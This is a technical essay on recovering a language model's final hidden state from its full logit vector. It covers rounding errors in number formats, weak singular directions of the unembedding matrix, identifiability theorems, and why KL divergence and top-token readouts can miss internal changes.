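Someone who knows a model's output layer can easily test whether a logit vector came from that model, by undoing the layer and checking whether the result has length 1. Finlayson and colleagues tried this with outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss. They first moved each output into the other models' subspaces, so that the subspace alone could not identify its source. The true source still gave the result closest to length 1, by several orders of magnitude, and the test even distinguished the finished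 Olmo 2 from its previous checkpoint. So the full outputs of real models contain precise information about the lengths of normalized states, but an outsider can't read it without first fitting the ellipsoid.

### What an unknown linear map preserves

For a large model, then, the observer realistically has G⁻¹h. How much that matters depends on what she wants to know.

| Property | After an unknown invertible map | After an unknown rotation |
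|---|---|---|
| Whether two states are identical | kept | kept |
| Whether a linear classifier can separate two groups of states | kept | kept |
| Linear relations, such as one state being the average of two others | kept | kept |
| Angles and distances between states | lost | kept |
| Which of several states is the nearest | lost | kept |
| The value of each coordinate | lost | lost |

Every linear classifier on the hidden state h has an equivalent on G⁻¹h. If the first has weights w, the second has weights Gᵀw and computes the same number, w·h. Classifiers trained on h and on G⁻¹h with a limited set of examples may still perform differently, because many training methods tend to produce a wide gap between the classes, and G can change the width of that gap.

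The toy model shows that the observer's coordinates can distort distances enough to change a state's nearest neighbour. In the true coordinates, the third state is (7, 6), which is 6.7 from the second state and 7.1 from the first. In the observer's coordinates, it is 3.0 from the second and 2.2 from the first. The angle between the first two states also grows from 45 to 90 degrees.

Individual neurons can't be identified even when the hidden state is recovered up to a rotation. Each recovered coordinate is a mixture of all the real ones, so if the model's coordinate 1,200 responds to French text, for example, an observer can't tell.

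To test the claim that hidden states move while token readouts barely do, an outsider with exact logits can tell whether h moved and find the ratio between the sizes of two changes in the same direction. She would need the weights to measure how far the state moved in the model's own units, or to reproduce measurements like the cosine similarities that Wani and colleagues reported.

### Two models with the same outputs

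The compensating changes described above build a second model by modifying the first. Two models that different people trained separately, from different random starting weights, could also happen to produce the same probabilities. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that, under a condition on the token rows, the final hidden states of two such models can differ only by an invertible linear map.

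The proof is short. If two models give every token the same probability, the difference between the log-probabilities of any two tokens s and t is also the same in both. Writing the second model's quantities with a prime,

$$(w'_s - w'_t)\cdot h' = (w_s - w_t)\cdot h.$$

Choosing d pairs of tokens and stacking the row differences into square matrices L′ and L gives L′h′ = Lh. If both matrices are invertible, h′ = (L′)⁻¹Lh, where (L′)⁻¹L doesn't depend on the prompt. The diversity condition is that some set of d pairs makes both matrices invertible. The same theorem covers the observer's reconstruction, because W̃ and G⁻¹h act as a second model with the same outputs.

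Roeder and colleagues also compared the four published sizes of GPT-2, which fall outside the theorem because their outputs aren't identical. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and measured how well linear combinations of one model's states correlated with those of another. The last layer's states were much more strongly correlated across models than those from three earlier layers, as expected if the theorem held approximately. But correlation doesn't measure how close the relationship between the models' states is to an exact linear map.

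*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models of different widths and to models that fail the diversity condition. Its version of diversity requires both the hidden states and the differences between token rows to span all d dimensions. These are nearly the same assumptions as in Lemma 4.1, with row differences in place of rows because the outputs are probabilities. When diversity fails, two models with identical outputs still match up to a linear map in the part of the hidden state that affects the probabilities. The rest can differ without limit, and the difference cannot be detected from the outputs.

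Marconato and colleagues explain why researchers keep finding the same linear patterns in different language models. Suppose a linear function of a model's hidden state after a passage predicts how the model would answer "Is the text written in English?" if someone appended that question. They prove that, under suitable conditions, either every model with the same output distribution has this property or none does. Under those conditions, an outsider who finds such a pattern in her recovered states can conclude that the real states have it too.

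She can detect some patterns without recovering any states. For example, the difference between the rows for "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". In the part of the space that affects the outputs, this is true exactly when

$$\log\frac{p(\text{easy})}{p(\text{easiest})} = \beta \log\frac{p(\text{lucky})}{p(\text{luckiest})}$$

for every prompt, with the same nonzero number β each time. Anyone with the log-probabilities of those four tokens can look for a prompt that breaks the pattern.

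These theorems all assume that the outputs are exactly equal, and near-equality guarantees much less. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have a small KL divergence between their output distributions without having similar hidden states, even when the comparison ignores differences that leave the outputs unchanged. The paper also defines another distance between distributions for which closeness does guarantee similar states. This result compares two different models, whereas the "barely moved" finding compares two states of the same model, but it is still a reason not to treat a small KL divergence as evidence that little has changed inside.

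## How much do rounding and weak directions spoil the recovery?

Someone who knows the unembedding matrix W and has the full logit vector in an ordinary 16-bit format can probably recover most of the final hidden state h to within about 1%. This is a rough estimate, because nobody seems to have published a direct measurement. The large errors fall along a few directions that barely affect the logits, about a dozen in GPT-2 Small. Rounding can make the recovered values along these directions useless, even when W has full column rank and h could be recovered exactly from unrounded logits.

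### How the inverse amplifies noise

The singular value decomposition shows where the errors go. It writes W as

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i\, a_i v_i^\top,$$

where the v_i are perpendicular directions of the hidden state and each a_i is a pattern of changes over the vocabulary. All of these vectors have length 1. When h moves by 1 along v_i, the logits move by σ_i times the pattern a_i.

Suppose the observer's logits contain errors e, so that she has Wh + e instead of Wh. The pseudo-inverse then returns h plus an error of its own, and the part of that error along v_i is

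$$\frac{a_i \cdot e}{\sigma_i}.$$

If each logit has an independent error of about 0.01, then a_i · e is also about 0.01, because a_i has length 1. Dividing by a singular value of 100 gives an error in h of 0.0001 along that direction, while dividing by a singular value of 0.1 gives an error of 0.1. Coordinates of a normalized state are typically around 1 in size, so the first error is negligible and the second is about a tenth of the coordinate.

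Rounding can erase a weak direction entirely. Suppose we divide the second column of the toy model's matrix by 100, so that the rows for "cup", "glass", "bowl" and "Tuesday" become (1, 0.01), (1, 0), (0, 0.01) and (−1, 0). The state h = (2, 1) now gives the logits 2.01, 2, 0.01 and −2. The observer can still recover (2, 1) from the exact logits. But if they are rounded to one decimal place, they become 2.0, 2.0, 0.0 and −2.0, and the pseudo-inverse returns (2, 0), which has the correct first coordinate but has lost the second.

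Real models have many more tokens, which greatly reduces the error. The square of σ_i is the sum of the squared components of all the token rows along v_i. If 100,000 rows each have a component of about 0.02 along some direction, its singular value is about 6.3. With errors of 0.01, the whole vocabulary gives the coordinate along that direction to within 0.0016, while a single logit would give it only to within 0.5, even if the observer already knew all the other coordinates.

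Averaging works even for changes much smaller than the rounding step. If logits are rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.125 and a shift in h moves each of them by 0.02, most rounded logits stay the same. But because the true values are scattered between the steps, about 16% of them round to the next step, or about 16,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000. Someone who sees only the top few tokens could easily miss the shift.

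All this assumes that the errors are independent. If 100,000 errors of 0.01 lined up with a_i, then a_i · e would be 3.2 instead of 0.01, and averaging would not help. Rounding is unlikely to align the errors this way, but a systematic distortion of the logits might come closer to doing so.

Recovery does not amplify errors that arise before the multiplication by W. If a machine computes a slightly different state h′, the logits are Wh′ and the observer recovers h′. Finlayson and colleagues found in 2024 that OpenAI's API gave several slightly different outputs for the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. An observer could still accurately recover the hidden state behind each output. Combining logits from several copies into one vector would cause a worse problem, because that vector might not correspond to any single hidden state.

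### What the number formats allow

Computers store a logit with a fixed number of significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Brett (2026) explains in *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds* that bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps only 8 of these digits. Float16, the other common 16-bit format, keeps 11, and float32 keeps 24.

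| Format | Gap between 1 and 2 | Gap between 4 and 8 | Gap between 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.0078 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| float16 | 0.00098 | 0.0039 | 0.016 |
| float32 | 0.00000012 | 0.00000048 | 0.0000019 |

Rounding to the nearest value causes an error of at most half the gap between adjacent representable values, and typically about 0.29 times that gap. For a bfloat16 logit between 16 and 32, the typical error is 0.036.

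Brett measured the effect of rounding in Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which has a hidden width of 2,560 and a vocabulary of 248,320. He computed the difference between the two highest logits at 256,577 positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. In bfloat16, these differences had only 223 distinct values. When he repeated the multiplication by W in float32, using the same stored hidden states, they had 238,399. The hidden states therefore still contained the fine detail that was lost in the original final multiplication.

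*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) also traces most of the difference between a model's logits at different precisions to this multiplication, and proposes the same repair. Recomputing earlier layers as well made the agreement worse. The repair needs h, so a researcher with a downloaded model can use it, but an API customer has to work with the logits the provider computed.

Floating-point rounding is coarser for the log-probabilities of improbable tokens, because these values are larger in magnitude. In bfloat16, values near −0.41 are 0.002 apart, while values near −20 are 0.125 apart. Most tokens in the vocabulary are improbable, so their log-probabilities are rounded coarsely. An observer can reduce the error somewhat by giving the likely tokens more weight when solving for h.

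Rounding log-probabilities to two decimal places changes each one by at most 0.005, which would be quite accurate. Rounding the probabilities themselves loses much more information. With four decimal places, every probability below 0.00005 becomes zero, and zero has no logarithm. Since probabilities sum to 1, at most 20,000 tokens can be above that threshold, so in a vocabulary of 100,000, at least 80,000 entries become useless.

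Outsiders may also add errors when they assemble a logit vector from an API that shows only a few entries at a time. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* compares several ways of doing this. Its most precise method agreed with the true logits to 23 bits on average, close to float32 precision, and its least precise to 6.1 bits, worse than bfloat16. Rounding sometimes helps the outsider, though. Chen and Gong use it to find the shared constant that the softmax removes.

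### Numerical rank and the missing directions of GPT-2 Small

An observer who doesn't know W first has to find out how many directions the logit vectors span. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* sorts the singular values and cuts the list where the ratio between consecutive values is largest. The number of values above the cut is the numerical rank. It counts only the directions that stand out clearly from the noise, so it can miss a weak one.

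Suppose a stack has five real directions, with singular values of 900, 40, 12, 5 and 0.01, followed by noise values of 0.002, 0.0015 and so on. The successive ratios are 22.5, 3.3, 2.4, 500, 5 and 1.3. The largest is 500, after the fourth value, so the rule gives a rank of 4 and counts the weak fifth direction as noise. If the observer had the same logits in a more precise format, the noise values might be around 10⁻¹². The ratio after the fifth value would then be about ten billion, and the rule would correctly give 5.

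GPT-2 Small, where the method found only 757 of the 768 dimensions, seems to be a real example. To find out why, the paper collected the model's final hidden states for 10,000 queries and computed the singular values of that collection. At the default precision the states varied along only 757 directions. In float64, a format with 53 significant binary digits, all 768 appeared, but the last dozen or so were far smaller than the rest. (The paper is inconsistent about the default, giving it as 32-bit in one place and bfloat16 in another.)

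The paper attributes this to an embedding matrix of rank 757, though the singular values it plots are those of the states. Separately, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues) reports that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th. The two counts are close, but the first comes from the states and the second from the weights, so they may not refer to exactly the same directions.

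The number of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions that an observer can recover therefore depends on the precision of the logits. With W and float64 logits, she could solve for all of them. With coarser logits, she gets about 757 good coordinates and a dozen that are mostly noise. Without W, she also can't tell which way the missing directions point. More prompts help until their number approaches the size of the vocabulary, because up to then the singular values of real directions grow faster than those of noise.

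Storing a model's weights in fewer bits does little to hinder the recovery. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* repeats its test on LLaMA 7B at 8 and 4 bits and finds the same width from the same number of queries as at 16 bits. Rounding the weights mostly just produces a slightly different model, whose logits are still a matrix times a hidden state. An observer who knows the rounded matrix can invert it as before, but rounding after the multiplication does harm the recovery.

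### What the weak directions carry

Errors in the weak directions matter much only if those directions hold something of interest. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) tested whether they do in the LLaMA 2 models. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the unembedding matrix has one very large singular value, whose direction tracks how common each token is. The remaining singular values decline noticeably only at the very end. Cancedda called the weakest 5% of directions (256 of 5,120) "dark".

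Removing the dark part of the vectors after an early layer made the model's predictions much worse. Cancedda then replaced the dark part with the one from a different text at the same position, and the predictions no longer got much worse. This swap changed every position except the first, where all texts begin with the same marker. The dark directions thus seem to serve mainly as an "attention sink". An attention head, the part of a layer that brings in information from other positions, must always spread a fixed amount of attention over the text, and it can put any excess on the first token. In the 13-billion-parameter model, layer 3 gives that token a large vector that lies almost entirely in the dark directions.

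The last few layers erase this vector and replace it with one that encodes the prediction. So the biggest dark signal that Cancedda found is in the middle of the network, and an observer at the output wouldn't see it even with exact logits.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found that weak directions can affect a model's confidence. Some neurons in the last layer, which they call entropy neurons, have large weights but hardly affect the logits directly. In GPT-2 Small, these neurons write almost exclusively into the dozen or so directions with nearly zero singular values, which makes the state longer before the final normalization. The normalization then divides by a larger number, so the components in all other directions shrink and the logits move closer together. The model becomes less confident, but its ranking of the tokens stays much the same.

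Stolfo and colleagues tested how much a neuron's effect depends on the normalization by holding the neuron at its average activation, with the normalization scale either free to respond or frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. When GPT-2 Small read a passage for the second time, capping one entropy neuron at its earlier average reduced the entropy of the predictions, which measures how spread out they are, by up to 70%. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B, though for LLaMA 2 7B they simply defined the weak directions as the bottom 40, about 1% of the total.

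Xu compared weak directions with random ones in ten models, including Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models from 2025. In every model, changes along the weakest 5% of directions moved the logits less than random changes of equal length. Xu measures this movement by squared distance, so if the weak changes produced a quarter of the squared distance that random changes did, their singular values would be about half the usual size and the noise about twice as large. The result is an average over the weakest 5% of directions, so a few of them could still have singular values near zero.

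The standard way to limit noise in an inverse is to drop the smallest singular values and fill in an average value for those coordinates. In all ten models in Xu's experiments, replacing the weakest 5% of the state's coordinates with their averages changed the predicted distribution several times more, in KL divergence, than a random change of equal length. The rows of the two leading candidates, such as "cup" and "glass", differ much more along the weak directions than the rows of two arbitrary tokens do. Singular values don't reflect this difference because they weight every token equally.

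Xu also removed 5, 10 and 20% of the directions from W. In every model, removing those with the smallest singular values raised the prediction loss more than removing random ones. Dropping weak directions may still give the observer a more accurate state by ordinary distance, but it would discard information that helps distinguish between the most likely tokens. She would do better to drop only the directions where the noise is larger than the coordinate.

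### Using the known length

The final normalization supplies one more equation. Before the gains, RMSNorm gives every state u a length of √d. An observer with the weights can fold the gains into W, so that the singular directions v_i are perpendicular directions of u. By Pythagoras,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} (v_i \cdot u)^2 = d.$$

If only one coordinate m is missing, subtracting the squares of all the others from d and taking the square root gives m up to its sign.

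Using the vector's known length to recover a missing coordinate, m, works best when m is large. With d = 4,096 the full length is 64, and if m = 1, the other coordinates have a combined length of 63.992. An error of 0.004 in that combined length would change the estimate of m from 1 to about 0.7 or 1.2. If m were 20, the same error would change the estimate by less than 0.02.

Real normalization layers add a small constant ε before dividing, which introduces another error by leaving the state slightly shorter than √d. With ε = 0.00001 and a pre-normalization state whose coordinates are around 1, the shortfall is 0.0003, which is harmless. If the coordinates were around 0.1, the shortfall would be 0.03, more than enough to hide a missing coordinate of 1. Finlayson and colleagues report that this effect gets weaker in larger models.

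When a dozen coordinates are missing, as in GPT-2 Small, the equation gives only their combined size. That size is still informative about entropy neurons, which work by changing it. The observer could tell that the state had grown along the weak directions, because the other coordinates would have shrunk, but could not tell how the growth was divided among those directions.

### How large the errors are likely to be

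No published work appears to measure the error in a hidden state reconstructed from a full logit vector. This would be simple to test on any open model by saving the true state h, rounding the logits, applying the pseudo-inverse and comparing the result with h.

For a rough calculation, suppose the singular values are around 6.3, as in the earlier example with 100,000 tokens, and the logits are in bfloat16 with sizes between 16 and 32. Each coordinate of h then has an error of about 0.006, or 0.6% of its typical size. The error would be 1% along a direction with a singular value of 3.6, but along one with a singular value of 0.01 it would be 3.6, several times a coordinate's typical size. Brett gives 1 to 8 as the typical size of logits in Qwen3.5-4B, which would make these errors at least four times smaller.

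Errors of this size would not hide the changes that studies of model internals report. In the vision-language experiments by Wani and colleagues, the mildest change, a shifted image, lowered the cosine similarity of the last-layer state to 0.989. For a state of fixed length, this means it moved by about 15% of its length, some 25 times the estimated error. Pasted text lowered the similarity to 0.866, a movement of about 52%. Someone with the full logits and the weights should therefore be able to detect both changes, unless the movement lay almost entirely along the near-zero directions.

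The closest thing to a test is the length check by Finlayson and colleagues, in which the recovered states were much closer to length 1 for the true source than for any other model. If noise along weak directions had overwhelmed the inverse, the recovered states would have been too long. But a length check can miss smaller errors. An error of 0.05 at right angles to a state of length 1 increases its length to only 1.00125, so a recovered state could be 5% away from the true one while its length is off by only about a tenth of a percent.

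## When the hidden state moves, do token readouts barely move?

The final hidden state h can change a lot while the top tokens and the KL divergence barely change. But if the unembedding matrix W has full column rank, the full logit vector stays nearly the same only when h moves along directions where W has small singular values. Studies that report little change in readouts have mostly measured KL divergence or checked a few particular tokens, often after changing an intermediate hidden state. None of the language-model experiments below compared the full logit vectors before and after the change, so their finding holds for the readouts they used but is untested for the full logit vector.

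### Two measures of the same move

Suppose that h changes by δ, so the logits change by x = Wδ. The KL divergence from the old distribution p to the new one p′ is then exactly

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \log\sum_t p_t e^{x_t} - \sum_t p_t x_t.$$

In matrix form, the approximation for small changes (half the variance of x under p) is

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top W^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)W\delta,$$

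where diag(p) is a matrix with the probabilities along its diagonal. Bell uses the same kind of expansion for states in earlier layers.

The length of the logit change, ‖Wδ‖, doesn't involve probabilities at all. It has a floor set by the smallest singular value of W:

$$\|W\delta\| \ge \sigma_{\min}\,\|\delta\|.$$

The same inequality holds for centred logits and the centred version of W. A few near-zero singular values can make the lower bound very small, but moving the hidden state in most directions changes the logits by much more than the bound.

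KL divergence and the distance between logit vectors differ most for rare tokens. If a token has a probability of one in a million and we raise its logit by 3, leaving the others alone, the token becomes about 20 times more likely, but the KL is only 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ nats. Raising the logit of a token with a probability of one half by 3 moves the logit vector by the same distance but gives a KL of 0.86 nats, about 53,000 times as much. Raising that token's logit by just 0.011 would give the same KL as raising the rare token's by 3.

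The KL also depends on how confident the model was before the move. In the toy model for "She poured the milk into the", increasing the first coordinate of h by 2 raises the logits of "cup" and "glass" by 2, leaves "bowl" unchanged and lowers "Tuesday" by 2. If the state starts at (2, 1), the KL is 0.11 nats. If it starts at (10, 5), where "cup" already has a probability of 99.3%, the KL is 0.00005 nats, although the state moves by 18% of its length. The log-probabilities of "cup" and "glass" also barely change there, but the four logits change by the same amounts from both starting points.

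### What the unembedding matrix allows

The example with one rare token is artificial, because the softmax bottleneck ties the logits together.

Suppose someone raises a rare token's logit by 3 using the shortest possible δ, which points along that token's row of W. If the rows were random vectors of equal length in 4,096 dimensions, every other logit would change by about 3/64, or 0.05. With 100,000 tokens, the total logit change would have a length of about 15, five times the rare token's own contribution. The changes to the other logits could also add about 0.001 nats of KL, some 70 times as much as changing the rare token's logit alone. Trained rows aren't random, and the rows for similar words such as "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" probably point in similar directions, which would make some of these side effects larger.

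However, h can change in many directions without changing the relative probabilities of the likely tokens. Suppose 50 tokens are plausible in some context. Keeping their relative probabilities fixed imposes 49 linear conditions on δ, which leaves at least 4,047 of 4,096 dimensions free. (The final normalization removes about one more.) If the other tokens have a total probability of 1%, and none of their logits moves by more than 1 relative to those of the plausible tokens, then by the exact formula the KL can't exceed 0.0072 nats, even if almost 100,000 logits move noticeably.

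A move in the hidden state can cause only a small KL even if it doesn't mainly affect the unlikely tokens. Using the earlier rough figures (a state of length 64, singular values around 6.3 and 100,000 tokens), suppose h moves by 15% of its length in a random direction. The logit vector moves by about 60, and each logit changes by about 0.19, five times the typical bfloat16 rounding error for logits between 16 and 32. The KL is at most about 0.02 nats, and a token with a probability of 50% would typically end up near 45% or 55%. Most researchers would probably say that this prediction had barely moved.

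These calculations show that such moves are possible, but experiments are needed to establish whether real prompts and interventions produce them. The reverse happened in Xu's experiments on the weakest directions of W, where measuring only the logit distance would have underestimated the effect on the next token.

### Two models can agree on the output and differ inside

The problem with KL is clearest when we compare two different models. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small KL doesn't guarantee similar hidden states, using a construction that depends on unlikely tokens.

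In the first model, every token's row has the same length, ρ, and the rows point in different directions. For each input, the hidden state lies closest to the row of the correct token. The second model assigns the same rows to different tokens, and each hidden state moves with its token's row. Both models choose the same token for every input, but tokens that were neighbours in the first model may be far apart in the second. As ρ grows, both models put almost all their probability on the correct token, so their disagreement about the other tokens adds less to the KL divergence between them. In a simulation, increasing ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. The mean canonical correlation between the two sets of hidden states, which is 1 when one set is a linear transformation of the other, never rose above 0.001.

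Their experiment with trained image classifiers is less conclusive. One training run placed trucks between cars and ships, while another placed them between cars and horses. The two models had nearly equal test losses, but the KL between them was about 1.1 nats, which is large for ten classes. The pair therefore illustrates the rearrangement but doesn't show that it happens at a small KL.

The paper's alternative distance does limit how different the hidden states can be. For each label, it measures how much the two models' rescaled log-probabilities differ from one input to another, then takes the largest value over all labels, so an improbable label counts as much as a likely one. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the hidden states, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2dε, where d is the width of the hidden state. The bound is therefore informative only when ε is below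 1/(2d), which is about 0.00012 for a width of 4,096.

A later paper uses a simpler measure, the distance between the two models' centred logits. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that its square is always at least twice the KL. If the full logits barely move, the KL must therefore be small. The inequality in the other direction needs every probability to be at least some τ:

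$$\|\ell - \ell'\|^2 \le \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where ℓ and ℓ′ are centred. They state both inequalities as averages over inputs, but each holds for any two output distributions, so they apply to two states of one model as well.

The second bound is almost useless for a language model. With 100,000 tokens, τ can't be larger than 0.00001, since the probabilities sum to 1. Even at that value, a KL of 0.01 nats only guarantees that the logits moved by no more than 728, or an average of about 2.3 per token. If τ is 0.000001, the limit rises to about 2,760. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the dependence on τ is tight apart from the logarithms, so a better proof wouldn't help much.

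They also bound the difference between two models' hidden states by a multiple of the logit distance divided by a smallest singular value. For two states of the same model, the inequality ‖Wδ‖ ≥ σ_min‖δ‖ already gives such a bound. The bound for two models is weaker because it uses the smallest singular value across all sets of d + 1 tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens probably contains some set whose rows are close to dependent, which would make that value very small.

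To test whether the choice of measure matters, Nielsen and colleagues trained student classifiers to imitate a teacher. Some students minimized the KL to the teacher's outputs and others minimized a distance between logits. On a small artificial task with seven labels, all the students were 99.9% accurate, but the mean canonical correlation between their hidden states and the teacher's was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the logit students. In another experiment, the teacher learned to classify birds and to represent attributes such as crest colour. The KL students classified the birds well, but linear classifiers could recover the attributes from their states only slightly better than chance.

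This supports the idea that unlikely outputs can reflect structure that the top answer doesn't show. But on both of those tasks, the logit students ended up with a smaller KL to the teacher than the KL students did, so some of the difference may come from the KL students not having trained as well. All the models were also image or toy classifiers with hidden widths of 50 or less.

### What the language-model experiments measured

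Three experiments on language models found changes or information inside the network that the chosen readout barely showed. Bell altered states and measured the effect on the output. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) changed a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its states and looked for the answer at intermediate layers. *Learning to Read Out* followed models through pretraining and compared their states with their answers. For comparison, the table also includes the two papers on pairs of models.

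| Source | Where the state was | Token readout | Comparison of full logit vectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell | Middle layer | KL over the whole vocabulary, and the top token | No |
| Nadaf | Early and later layers | Whether the correct token was in the top 10 | No |
| *Learning to Read Out* | Final hidden state | Which of two tokens had the higher logit | No |
| Nielsen and colleagues, 2025 | Final hidden state | KL, and a distance using log-probabilities | Partly, through log-probabilities |
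| Nielsen and colleagues, 2026 | Final hidden state | KL, and the distance between logits | Yes, in image and toy classifiers |

Bell chose the directions by computing the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the state, which shows how a small change in the state would affect the loss. Across a sample of texts, Bell found the 128 directions in which these gradients were strongest. One intervention removed those directions from a state halfway up the network, and the other kept only those directions. The remaining layers then ran as usual. The table gives the median KL between the original and altered predictions, in nats.

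| Model | Remove the 128 directions | Keep only the 128 directions |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.006 | 3.05 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.065 | 5.29 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.201 | 10.54 |
| GPT-2 Small | 5.85 | 2.97 |
| GPT-2 XL | 7.01 | 4.26 |

The results for the newer models are surprising because the interventions removed the directions to which the loss was supposedly most sensitive, so the quadratic formula would predict a large KL. Bell concludes that the formula doesn't apply to such a large change and that the later layers bring the model's prediction back close to the original. In the GPT-2 models, the later layers don't do this, and removing those directions does more damage than removing all the others.

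The 128 directions are also poorly determined in the largest models, for which Bell used only 200 texts. In Mistral-7B, they accounted for 99.3% of the squared gradients in the texts used to find them but only 6.7% in a second set of 200. So Bell may have removed directions that weren't especially sensitive for new text. This can't explain the whole result, because TinyLlama shows the same pattern with 2,000 texts. Keeping only 128 directions also discards nearly all of the state, so we should expect it to do more damage than removing 128.

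A transplant experiment partly avoids that last problem because it replaces part of the state instead of deleting it. For 25 pairs of unrelated prompts, Bell replaced the 128-direction part of Mistral-7B's state for one prompt with the same part of its state for the other. The prediction moved by only 0.03 nats, and the top token stayed the same in 96% of cases. Replacing everything except that part moved the prediction by 5.91 nats and brought it within 0.59 nats of the other prompt's prediction.

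Bell also made small edits to prompts for GPT-2 Small and counted how many internal features switched on or off. The features came from a transcoder, a separately trained tool that breaks a network's activity into thousands of simpler parts. Changing "In the year 2025" to "In the year 2026" switched 3,743 features but gave a KL of only 0.033 nats. A change to the text "import numpy as np" switched only 669 features but gave a KL of 0.496 nats and changed the top token. In this small set of 12 edits, the number of features that switched was a poor guide to how much the output changed.

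None of these results shows how far the final hidden state moved. The later layers may have restored h almost exactly, or h may have moved in a way that mainly affected unlikely tokens. Bell measured the full output distribution, so comparing the centred logits during the experiment could have distinguished these explanations, except for movement along the weak directions.

### Looking for one answer

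The other two experiments used narrower readouts, which can miss a change even when it alters many logits substantially.

Nadaf tested function vectors, which can make a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. Nadaf made each vector by averaging the model's state over prompts with correct examples of a task and subtracting the average over prompts with incorrect examples. Adding the vector at an early or middle layer often made the model perform the task, such as naming a country's capital or giving a word's opposite. The study covered 12 tasks and six versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

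The readout was the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and W to a state from an earlier layer. Nadaf recorded how often the correct token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens. In the base version of Llama, steering towards capitals succeeded in up to 88% of cases when the vector was added at layer 4. The correct token was in the lens's top ten in at most 5.6% of cases without steering and 7.8% with it. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, by contrast, a vector for naming the colour of an object raised this rate from 1.2% to 91.8%.

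The near-zero change in Llama and Gemma therefore concerns whether one token entered the top ten. The lens uses the same W as the output, so someone with the lens's full logit vector could recover the normalized intermediate state by applying the pseudo-inverse of W. Adding a vector to the intermediate state must have changed the full lens logits, unless it changed only the state's length, which normalization removes. Among other explanations, Nadaf suggests that the added vectors may act in a subspace orthogonal to W. If W has full column rank, no such subspace exists, although an added vector could lie mostly in directions that have little effect on the logits.

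Another of Nadaf's tests suggests that the function vectors do affect token scores, though they seldom favour the answers. Nadaf passed the vectors themselves through the normalization and W and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Even for vectors that steered the model successfully more than 90% of the time, these tokens were usually unrelated fragments such as "deo" and "aber".

Part of the gap between steering and the lens may also come from scoring. The lens was scored on the first token of the answer, whereas the study appears to have counted steering as successful if the answer occurred anywhere in a few generated tokens. A reply such as "the city of Paris" would pass the steering test even if "Paris" was never among the ten most likely first tokens. In the task of naming a word's first letter, a match somewhere in three tokens could easily happen by chance. This task had the widest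 gap in the study, 96% for steering against 4.7% for the lens.

*Learning to Read Out* comes closest to testing h itself. It trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on the final hidden state to detect whether a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet" had a singular or plural subject. It compared the probes' accuracy with how often the model gave the correct verb ("are") a higher logit than the wrong one ("is").

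In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was close to perfect by training step 512, about 0.4% of the way through pretraining, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. Replacing W with the version from any other intermediate checkpoint did not improve the model's choice. The information was in h, but along a direction that the difference between the two verbs' rows of W did not capture.

The full logits may still have contained the information. The study compared h with only the difference between two logits. If W had full column rank at that checkpoint, a linear probe on all the exact logits could match the probe on h. Probing the full logit vector at the same checkpoints would test this and be easy to add.

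The result also concerns a brief period early in training, when W is changing quickly. In an experiment with four small models, the gap between a probe and the model's outputs closed sooner when W had a higher learning rate. Later in training, the models' outputs caught up with the probes on several tasks. The study is good evidence that a two-token readout can miss information that h already contains, but it is less useful for estimating how often this happens in a finished model.

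### Does the unseen movement matter?

There is a good case for ignoring a move in h that barely changes the probabilities. In a standard transformer, the final hidden state is only multiplied by W. Later positions use vectors from earlier layers at that position, but not h. If two final hidden states give almost the same distribution, replacing one with the other will almost never change the text, however far apart they are.

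By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event can differ by at most the square root of half the KL. For the rare token with a KL of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ nats, that limit is less than 0.3 percentage points. A small movement may also be no larger than the ordinary variation between two runs on different hardware. Bell points out that removing 128 directions from Mistral-7B changed its predictions less than standard 8-bit compression of the activations does, and many developers accept that loss to save memory.

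These arguments work best for very small KLs measured at the last layer. For a KL of 0.065 nats, Pinsker's inequality still allows a difference of 18 percentage points. KL also adds up over a text. An intervention that caused an average of 0.065 nats per position would total 65 nats over 1,000 tokens, enough to distinguish the altered model from the original with near certainty. A change in a middle layer can also affect later positions directly through attention, so a small effect on the next token doesn't show that the change was harmless. In Bell's experiments, adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1 to each coordinate of Mistral-7B's middle-layer state gave a KL of about 0.12 nats.

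Rare tokens can matter too when a model produces a lot of text. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to 20 in a million, it would appear about 20 times instead of once in a million draws from that distribution.

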